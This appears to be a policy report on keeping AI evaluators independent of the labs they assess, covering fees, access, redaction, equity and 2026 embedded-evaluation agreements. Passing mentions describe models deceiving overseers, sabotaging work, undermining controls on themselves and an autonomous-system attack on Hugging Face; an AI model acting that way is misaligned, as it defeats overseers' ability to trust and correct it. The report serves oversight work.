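# Funding arrangements that keep AI evaluators independent of the labs they assess

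## How money can influence an evaluation

AI evaluators are people and organisations that test AI models, or examine the safety practices of the companies that build them, and report what they find. The companies that develop the most capable models, called labs in this report, also test their own models. But labs earn money by releasing models, so customers and governments have reason to doubt their results. Outside evaluators can address that doubt only if they are free to report bad news, and many of them depend on the labs they assess for fees, access to unreleased models or their next job.

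### What evaluators do and who relies on them

A capability test measures what a model can do, especially where the ability could cause harm. The evaluator sets tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or planning a laboratory procedure, and scores the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests on GPT-5, a model used in ChatGPT. Outside teams measured how well it could hack, plan biology experiments, deceive its overseers and work alone for long stretches. The hacking and biology teams tested versions with and without safeguards, because a safeguard can hide an ability that a determined attacker would bring out.

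Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. Gray Swan, a company that gathers attacks through public competitions, publishes how often they work. In November 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would extract help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The usefulness of such a figure depends on how hard the testers tried. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the worst behaviour an evaluation uncovers is only a lower limit on what the model could do. A tester who stops early can therefore make a model look safer without reporting anything false.

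Evaluators also review a lab's claims about safety. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method and the evidence. It changed parts of the procedure in response to their recommendations and explained why it declined others. A review can also cover a lab's whole set of tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research organisation Transluce, describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks inside OpenAI, checking how well the lab's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

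The labs are the first to use the results. Safety evaluations help them decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards go with it, according to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) by Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. The results also matter to people who cannot look inside a lab. Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers, and add that a company or government agency without its own experts could rely on a shared outside assessment when deciding whether to adopt a model.

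Laws are starting to rely on evaluations too. An Illinois statute of July 2026 will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). A single finding can also influence public debate. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI, published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. Calls for new regulation followed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Most readers of these evaluations didn't hire the evaluator and have no say in its contract, so they would seldom learn that a finding had been softened before it reached them.

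### What independence means

An evaluator is independent to the extent that it can choose its methods, reach the findings that the evidence supports and publish them, without losing anything by doing so. It can have some of these freedoms without the others. A lab might let an evaluator test whatever it likes and then block the report, or promise free publication but allow only a test so narrow that there is little to publish. Freedom from loss is the hardest condition to meet, since an evaluator may have a contractual right to publish and still expect to be worse off for using it.

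Independence is different from competence. A lab's own safety staff probably know its models better than anyone, and some companies have internal audit teams that they describe as independent, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider such teams independent enough to give credible assurance on their own. An outsider with no ties to any lab may lack the skill to notice that a model is hiding an ability. In practice, requiring independence makes competent evaluators harder to find, because the specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI, and many experts hold shares in a lab. One compromise Brundage and colleagues suggest is to let recent lab employees do narrow technical jobs within an audit but not lead it.

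Expertise does not protect evaluators from bias. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation to forensic science, where laboratories had to develop safeguards because skilled, well-meaning examiners still saw what they expected to see. Their standard of neutrality allows evaluators to hold opinions about AI, as long as those opinions do not determine the findings in advance.

Outsiders can check whether an evaluator appears independent by looking at who paid, who owns shares, and who used to work where. Appearances can mislead in both directions. An evaluator that takes no fees may still fear losing access to the next model, while one on a long contract that the lab cannot cancel may speak freely even though it looks compromised. Appearances still matter, because readers cannot inspect an evaluator's motives and will discount a report that looks bought. But a rule that improves only appearances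 increases readers' confidence in the findings without making the findings more reliable.

### The channels of influence

Money can usually influence an evaluation without anyone lying. Evaluators make many judgement calls, such as how long to keep attacking a model or which result goes into the summary, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the criteria for passing or failing an evaluation are often unwritten. If no one has set the threshold in advance, an evaluator can favour the lab in each judgement and still have a defensible reason for it.

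Fees are the most obvious way money can influence an evaluation. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline it, and states that no payment ever depends on the result. That rule prevents a bonus for a favorable report but doesn't reduce an evaluator's reliance on the income. In other fields, auditing rules have typically treated a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI evaluators would struggle to stay under such a limit, and the arithmetic supports this. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from labs would need ten of them to keep each at 10%, or seven to keep each below 15%, and there are not many more frontier labs than that.

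The prospect of future contracts can also influence an evaluator. When the assessed party holds the selection right, meaning the power to choose, rehire or drop the evaluator, it can seek several assessments and use only the most favourable, which economists call shopping. Evaluators who expect this have a reason to be lenient from the start, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that labs' freedom to choose and pay their own evaluators creates that incentive now. Contracts for other services can have the same effect. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions from it in consulting fees, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, blame those fees for the auditor's silence when signs of fraud appeared.

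In-kind support is help other than money, such as computing credits or staff time. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Tokens are the units of text by which labs measure and sell the use of their models. An evaluator that lost its free tokens would have to buy them or do less work, so they create the same kind of dependence as a fee, even though they wouldn't appear in an account of its cash income.

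Future access is harder to replace than any of these. An accountant who loses one client can sell the same skills to another company, but an evaluator without a lab's permission cannot test its unreleased model at any price. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that could endanger the relationship. This pressure can exist without any threat from the lab. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews literature reporting that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

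Equity ties an evaluator's wealth to the lab's success. The problem is common because evaluation organizations hire former lab employees, who often hold shares they cannot yet sell, as Koivula and Tlaie note. These evaluators lose money when a bad report lowers the share price, even if the lab does not retaliate. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the lab under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule that would remove evaluators from an assessment if they or their immediate family own shares in the lab.

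An evaluator funded by donations does not depend on the lab for money, but donors have interests of their own. METR refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, which excludes the donors with the most obvious conflict of interest. Other donors may own shares in a lab, or may have given because they believe AI is dangerous, and those worried about AI might not welcome a reassuring report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations to their funding sources and found that a small set of recurring funders supports much of the outside testing. This adds to the pressure, because an evaluator that loses one large donor may have few others to turn to.

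Even an institution with secure funding can employ evaluators who hope for a job at a lab. Evaluators who used to work at labs have ties to them as well. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years, partly because she felt criticism would be easier from outside, TIME reported. Working at a lab teaches evaluators how labs operate, and Barnes's history hardly suggests deference. Evaluators and lab staff also often share friends and ways of thinking about AI risk, according to research that Kalkar and colleagues cite. Thinking alike may lead them to overlook the same dangers, even if they don't hope to gain anything.

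### The cost of candour

Several of these channels have a common structure: the evaluator has a relationship worth keeping, and an unwelcome finding makes it less likely to last. What the evaluator can expect to lose by reporting that finding is the cost of candour:

cost of candour = rise in the chance of losing the relationship × future value of the relationship

The expected cost to an evaluator of writing an unwelcome report rather than a mild one is C = (p₁ − p₀) × V, where p₁ is the chance that the lab ends the relationship after an unwelcome report, p₀ is the chance that it does so after a mild one, and V is the relationship's future value to the evaluator. Subtracting p₀ excludes losses the evaluator would have faced anyway, since labs also change evaluators for ordinary reasons.

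In a hypothetical example, a lab pays an evaluator 2 million dollars a year, and the evaluator hopes for four more years of work, worth 8 million dollars. The evaluator estimates a 10% chance of losing the lab as a client if its report is mild and a 40% chance if the report is frank. Because of that 30-percentage-point difference, a frank report lowers its expected future income by 0.30 × 8 million = 2.4 million dollars.

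That figure is high because it counts revenue rather than profit and does not discount future payments. If the evaluator discounts future income at 10% a year, the four payments are worth about 6.3 million dollars today and the cost falls to 1.9 million. If the work costs 1.5 million dollars a year and the evaluator could avoid that expense once the client was gone, only half a million a year is at stake, and candour costs 600,000 dollars before discounting. Small evaluators can seldom avoid the expense, because they cannot quickly lay off staff or find them other paying work.

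A promise that payment will not depend on results gives limited protection, because it covers only the present fee, while the cost of candour comes from losing later ones. To reduce that cost, a funder has to change one of the formula's two terms. It can take the decision to rehire away from the lab, so that candour adds less to the risk of not being rehired, or it can limit how much any one lab is worth to the evaluator.

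An evaluator that hides a problem also risks being found out. Suppose, still in the invented example, that exposure would cost the evaluator 10 million dollars in lost reputation. It would have to put the chance of exposure at 24% or more before it expected to lose as much by staying silent as by reporting the problem. The risk to its reputation therefore deters an evaluator only to the extent that someone is likely to check its work. Brundage and colleagues rightly say that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. But the fear of losing its reputation did not keep Arthur Andersen honest, even though that reputation was worth far more than Enron's fees, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

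The calculation leaves out some pressures. An evaluator who owns shares in a lab could lose the number of shares times any fall in the share price, whether or not the lab keeps working with them. The formula also measures temptation rather than its effect on the evaluation, since honest people resist temptation and biased people may never notice it.

### Three cases from other industries

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Under the issuer-pays arrangement, the seller of the bond chooses and pays the agency. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank whose package of loans missed the top grade at one agency would take it to another, and investors bought top-rated securities built on risky mortgages.

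In 2003 ten large investment banks settled charges that their analysts had recommended companies' shares to win banking business from those companies. The settlement required the banks to buy research from outside firms for five years, and at each bank an Independent Consultant, not the bank, chose the research.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Economists working with the state regulator ran an experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. Auditors for this group were assigned and paid from a central fund, and repeat measurements were taken to catch false readings. The other factories kept the old arrangement.

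A rating agency judges the bonds of the sellers that pay it, but the researchers paid under the 2003 settlement judged companies other than the banks that funded them. A bank had little to lose when outside research called a retailer's shares too expensive, unless the retailer was also its client. The settlement therefore tested separating who pays from who chooses the evaluator under fairly mild pressure. A lab that pays for an evaluation of its own model is in the same position as the bond seller, or the Gujarat factory under the old arrangement.

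## What labs pay for and what they control

An agreement between a lab and an evaluator sets the fee, but it also determines which models the evaluator sees, which findings are made public and whether the work continues the next year. Most of these agreements are private, but in 2026 labs and evaluators published summaries of several, from which readers can infer how much the lab controls.

### Reading an agreement

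Scope means the questions the evaluator may investigate. A lab that fears a particular finding can exclude that subject, and the evaluator can then report truthfully on everything else. METR's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), covers misbehaviour in a single training run, the lab's largest to date using reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour). OpenAI decides where METR searches, but METR sets its own priorities and methods within that run.

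The timing of a fee matters as well as its size. A lab that pays in full at the start has less influence over the evaluator than one that pays the same amount when it accepts the report.

Evaluators can't avoid some in-kind support, because labs seldom let an unreleased model leave their machines. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. Support that an evaluator can use only for the evaluation has little value to it afterwards, unlike the free tokens that METR also uses for research.

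Access covers models, documents and people. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too little, because a model can do serious harm inside the lab long before the public can use it, and many risks depend on the lab's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An agreement should also state who decides on requests for more access. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more, and OpenAI decides, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI also has a limited form of the selection right, since it must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

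Confidentiality clauses can hide the fact that an evaluator is working with a lab. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of secrecy, covering its funding and its dealings with labs as well as technical secrets. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which lab they are working with, and they use codenames. These precautions make labs more willing to share information, but they also prevent outsiders from counting how many evaluations began and never led to a report.

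A redaction clause lets a lab remove passages before publication, and labs have good reasons to want one. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's, would carry trade secrets to rivals. Another of Reuters' sources pointed out that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. The clause's wording therefore matters. "Non-public information" describes almost everything inside a lab, while a short list of categories lets the lab remove less. If the lab also settles disputes over what belongs on the list, the list restrains it less than it appears to.

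An evaluator can limit the damage by describing what is missing. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato explained on a public forum that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected the conclusions. METR (2026) went further when it reviewed a report on whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. It read the unredacted original and judged Anthropic's redactions by their scope and justification, among other criteria.

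Even when an evaluator describes a gap honestly, readers still have to rely on its judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this because research on how humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods. An accountant can certify accounts without publishing every receipt because other accountants would apply much the same rules. Two AI evaluators might disagree about the same evidence, and outsiders cannot tell whose reading is better if neither can publish that evidence.

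A lab that has the right to approve a report can block it, even if the contract doesn't call this a veto. A right to delay the report can have nearly the same effect, because a warning published three months after a model's release comes too late for customers who have already built products on it. Reports can be slow even without such a clause. METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims about its models as of 15 July 2026 appeared 97 and 113 days after that date.

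Termination clauses get the least attention, though they can keep the public from learning about an evaluation at all. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI completed the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. A fifth company could have started and withdrawn without the public knowing.

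Scope and access have the most effect on what an evaluator can find. Redaction, delay and veto affect what readers learn afterwards. The power to terminate influences the evaluator throughout, because the lab can use it after reading a draft.

### The forms in use

Labs often hire red teamers one by one. When OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it promised to pay members for each project and warned them that projects often came with non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely. In this arrangement, the lab recruits the testers, sets the task and the deadline, and collects the results. Each tester sees only some of the results and the lab writes the summary, so the published account can be selective even if every tester is candid. A tester who objects to the summary may be unable to say so publicly without breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

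Prizes for successful attacks reward testers for finding more problems. Like a bonus for favourable results, a prize depends on what testers find, but it encourages them to exaggerate problems rather than understate them. A lab can check for exaggeration by repeating the attack.

Commercial evaluators work as organisations and can refuse a job or negotiate better terms. A large firm with many clients may lose little if one lab leaves. But it may sell the lab other services, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron, or sell services that depend on the lab's products.

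Other evaluators accept access to a lab's models but no fee. METR has worked this way on pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donors pay METR's salaries, but each lab still decides whether to let METR test its unreleased models.

Embedding evaluators in a lab need not change who pays them, since they can take a fee or refuse one. The main advantage is that they can watch training and speak to staff instead of examining a finished product. The disadvantages are that they have closer contact with the people they are judging and that the lab has more secrets to redact.

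### FrontierMath

A dispute over a mathematics test involved both confidentiality and funding. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of original problems hard enough to take professional mathematicians hours or days to solve. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

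OpenAI had commissioned the problems, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know that. This became widely known in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not been told. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch. Epoch had told only some contributors that a lab was paying, and had not named the lab. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell them.

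OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train models on them. No evidence emerged that it broke that promise, but outsiders had no way to check. Even without training on the answers, a lab can use a test to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI ran the test that produced the 25% score itself.

Epoch explained in *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them so that it could test models on questions whose answers OpenAI had not seen. It also promised to tell future contributors from the outset who was paying and who would have access to their work. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10%. This does not prove that OpenAI's higher figure was false, since OpenAI may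 have let the model compute for longer, and the two runs used different versions of the model and of the problem set. But Epoch was able to publish a much less flattering score because it ran the test itself.

The size of the payment had little to do with these problems. The same grant would have caused far less trouble if it had been announced at the start and the solutions had stayed at Epoch.

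### The conditions evaluators asked for in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several labs called for embedded evaluators. NPR reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), dated 18 September, before any lab had published its terms for such access.

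The letter's signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They say labs should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and payment must never depend on the findings. They do not rule out fees from labs, so an evaluator could meet their conditions while earning most of its income from a single lab.

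Each lab should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly with one another or with the lab's staff. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the lab's board. The signatories accept temporary redactions to protect critical interests in areas such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. They want evaluators to have access comparable to that of the lab's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with relevant employees.

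The letter's condition on retaliation most directly addresses the risks evaluators take by being candid. Evaluators should have protection from vengeful lawsuits and funding that they can expect to continue after an unflattering report. The letter does not specify who would provide that funding. It cites AEF-1, a disclosure standard for evaluations, as one way to begin turning the conditions into enforceable rules.

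Some signatories work for evaluators, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio, although all signed in a personal capacity. Those who do stand to gain from better access and more secure funding, which is a reason to examine the letter's demands for access. But its conditions on ownership, side business and contingent pay would restrict evaluators themselves.

### Anthropic's arrangements

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access, including company hardware, a place to work and roughly the same internal tools as the lab's own risk assessors. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms in detail. Anthropic divides evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier see only what Anthropic chooses and need its approval to publish.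 Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require them to remove information in specified categories. They can say publicly whether they thought a removal was justified. METR is in the top tier, which has the same publication rights as the middle tier and much wider access.

Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls within a category, but METR can always state how much access it actually had. METR's embedded team does not see customer data or legally privileged material, and it normally does not see the internal design of the models. Anthropic's reasons for withholding the design are that a leak would be damaging, since METR also works with other labs, and that the design seldom matters for judging risk. It will share design details when they do matter, if someone at the company approves. The rest of METR, including researchers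 who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, must stay separate from the embedded team.

METR's first review after the announcement came out under older, weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, but credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the lab's safeguards, and doubted that the lab's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

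So an evaluator can be frank even when the lab can veto publication. But readers see only the reviews that labs did not veto, and those are weak evidence of how often labs use the veto or how much the possibility of one influences a draft.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the lab's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the report and listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, a wider power than the fixed categories it had described three weeks earlier. Readers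 therefore cannot rely on a general announcement to know the terms of a particular report, which are printed on the report itself.

METR's access to private documents still let it publish two findings that an outsider with only Anthropic's public report could hardly have reached. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the lab's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed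 the lab's own early-warning threshold by July.

SecureBio, a research organisation concerned with biological threats, has less freedom than METR. For a pilot review published in July, it received an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. Anthropic could veto or redact the result. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons. It is now reviewing a later report, and Anthropic will consider giving it wider access after that review. Even if Anthropic means well, it will decide on SecureBio's next engagement after reading SecureBio's findings. 春夏冬's account covers SecureBio's access and publication terms but gives no information about payment.

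The arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, is openly commercial. Anthropic published *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) on 18 September, the same day as the evaluators' letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Claude models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least 1 billion dollars in this field over five years. That is total spending on capacity, so Accenture's fee can't be worked out from it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026), neither of which exists yet as a source.

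Accenture has other business with Anthropic. The two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to sell and install Claude at large organisations, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture's developers also use Claude's coding tool. A report that called Claude unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's consulting sales even if Anthropic never complained. These ties appear to conflict with the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the lab.

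A limit on the share of income from one client would not catch the problem. If Anthropic's entire billion dollars went to Accenture in five equal yearly payments, each would be about 0.3% of the roughly 70 billion dollars Accenture earned in its 2025 financial year. The same contract could be most of the work at Faculty, which is much smaller. The limit would need to apply to the unit that does the evaluation, and to count the sales that depend on Claude.

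### OpenAI's agreements

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as embedded assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. 春夏冬's summary of Anthropic's tiers lists no right to delay publication.

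Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo plans two public reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

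Information from conversations with OpenAI staff is subject to an extra restriction. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the lab refuse to confirm an accurate but embarrassing account. Apollo may then report the refusal, but not the account.

Transluce is due to begin its six-week pilot in early December. It can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, but the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. This comes close to the letter's demand for direct contact with the board, and it means that at least one person who does not report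 to OpenAI's executives sees the results Transluce cannot publish.

METR has provisionally agreed to follow its examination of the training run with an assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that Goodfire turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but evaluating a possible buyer is awkward because a future offer could be worth far more than any fee.

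OpenAI promises that no payment depends on results, but we can't tell from that promise which assessors accept payment. Transluce has said that it does not, and METR's policy is to take no money from AI companies. OpenAI mentions tools and computing but no fee in its description of the first stage for Apollo, and it mentions no fee in its summary of Goodfire's role.

| Agreement | Access | Lab's control over publication | Who pays |
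|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Close to that of the lab's risk staff | No veto; redaction, with the lab deciding disputes | METR takes no lab funding; Anthropic supplies hardware and workspace |
| Anthropic and SecureBio (July review) | Unredacted report, extra documents and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Unclear |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Narrower than METR's | Tighter than for METR | Anthropic; fee not public |
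| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and staff | Redaction and requested delay; staff accounts need confirmation | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; fee unclear |
| OpenAI and METR | One large training run | Redaction and requested delay | METR takes no lab funding |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Redaction and requested delay; no results on internal-only models | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
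| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal workings of models in training | Redaction and requested delay | Unclear |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That defence is reasonable for a pilot, but the terms fall well short of what Altman offered in September. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer, although Anthropic's other evaluators have nothing comparable. Access alone won't make an evaluation good. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face,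 which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, also stressed expertise and repeatable tests.

### Whether staff can speak freely

An embedded evaluator gets much of its information from employees, who can point out a test that nobody ran or a warning that a manager ignored. They will do this only if they believe it is safe to speak up. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced its embedded assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

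OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a breach of trust, after its investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

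Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages. A lab has to be able to discipline someone who mishandles secrets, and contact with an evaluator cannot excuse every disclosure. But whoever is right, employees who watched three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute involving an evaluator may decide to tell the next evaluator less.

Clear permission would help, and OpenAI's new terms provide some. Apollo may talk to employees on a pre-approved list, who at least know that the conversation is allowed. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI would therefore learn of the approach before an employee could discuss a complaint about management. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to add people to the list, but such a request also identifies the person. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR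 team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. A written promise from either lab not to punish good-faith answers to an evaluator's questions would be stronger than encouragement, provided that someone other than the employee's managers judged whether the answers were in good faith.

### Access as a form of payment

The formula for the cost of candour applies to access as well as to fees. Suppose a lab has never paid an evaluator anything, but donors give the evaluator 5 million dollars a year because it can test the lab's unreleased models, and would give 3 million if it could test only public ones. If the evaluator hopes for three more years of access, that access is worth 6 million dollars to it. A frank report that raised the chance of losing access from 10% to 30% would cost it 0.20 × 6 million = 1.2 million dollars.

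Access also has value that is harder to price. It attracts skilled staff and gives the evaluator's opinions weight with governments. Researchers who care about AI risk may also sincerely believe that the world is safer with them inside the lab, so softening a criticism can feel responsible. They might therefore give in to pressure that someone who only wanted the money would resist.

METR took no fees from the companies covered in its Frontier Risk Report, but it wrote in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with them. This influenced both the option to exit silently and how readily METR challenged redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each decision is defensible by itself, and METR stands by its conclusions,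 but a reader choosing between labs would have wanted the comparisons.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, which include an enforceable contract with the METR team. Such a contract can bind both sides while it lasts, but it does not oblige Anthropic to sign another, and Anthropic describes its decision to admit evaluators as voluntary.

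However, ending the relationship would hurt the lab. If METR lost its access soon after a critical report, journalists and legislators would notice, and METR could explain what had changed because it has the right to describe its access. METR also works with several labs, so no single one can shut it down. These protections probably allowed its autumn reports to be so blunt. They are weaker for a small, little-known evaluator, and weaker still when a lab lets a short pilot expire. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details, so Transluce will write its first report while still negotiating the second assessment. Agreeing on the second assessment before the first report is due, with withdrawal allowed only for a listed breach such as a leak, would remove much of the pressure this creates and have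 almost no drawbacks.

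## When the assessed party chooses and pays: credit ratings

Rating agencies have long been in the position Transluce will be in this winter, writing a report for a client while hoping for another contract from it. Since the early 1970s, most bond sellers have chosen and paid the agencies that rate their bonds. Two or more agencies often rate the same bond, so economists can compare the ratings with one another, and later with whether the borrower repaid. Nobody can yet do this for AI evaluations on any significant scale.

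### How a bond gets its rating

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The borrower, called the issuer, is usually a company or a government, and it promises to pay interest and repay the loan on a set date. Three agencies dominate the rating business: Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. S&P's grades run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to BB and below. A bond rated BBB− or higher is investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or junk.

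Under the issuer-pays model, the issuer gives the agency its accounts and plans. Analysts apply the agency's published method, which leaves them room for judgement. The agency then publishes a grade that anyone can read for free, and revises it if the issuer's prospects change. A higher grade lets the issuer borrow at a lower interest rate, so the issuer wants a high grade, while the investor wants an accurate one.

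Each grade has an absolute meaning as well as a place in a ranking. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020) explains that S&P's AAA means a bond could survive a slump as deep as the Great Depression.

### Why issuers began to pay

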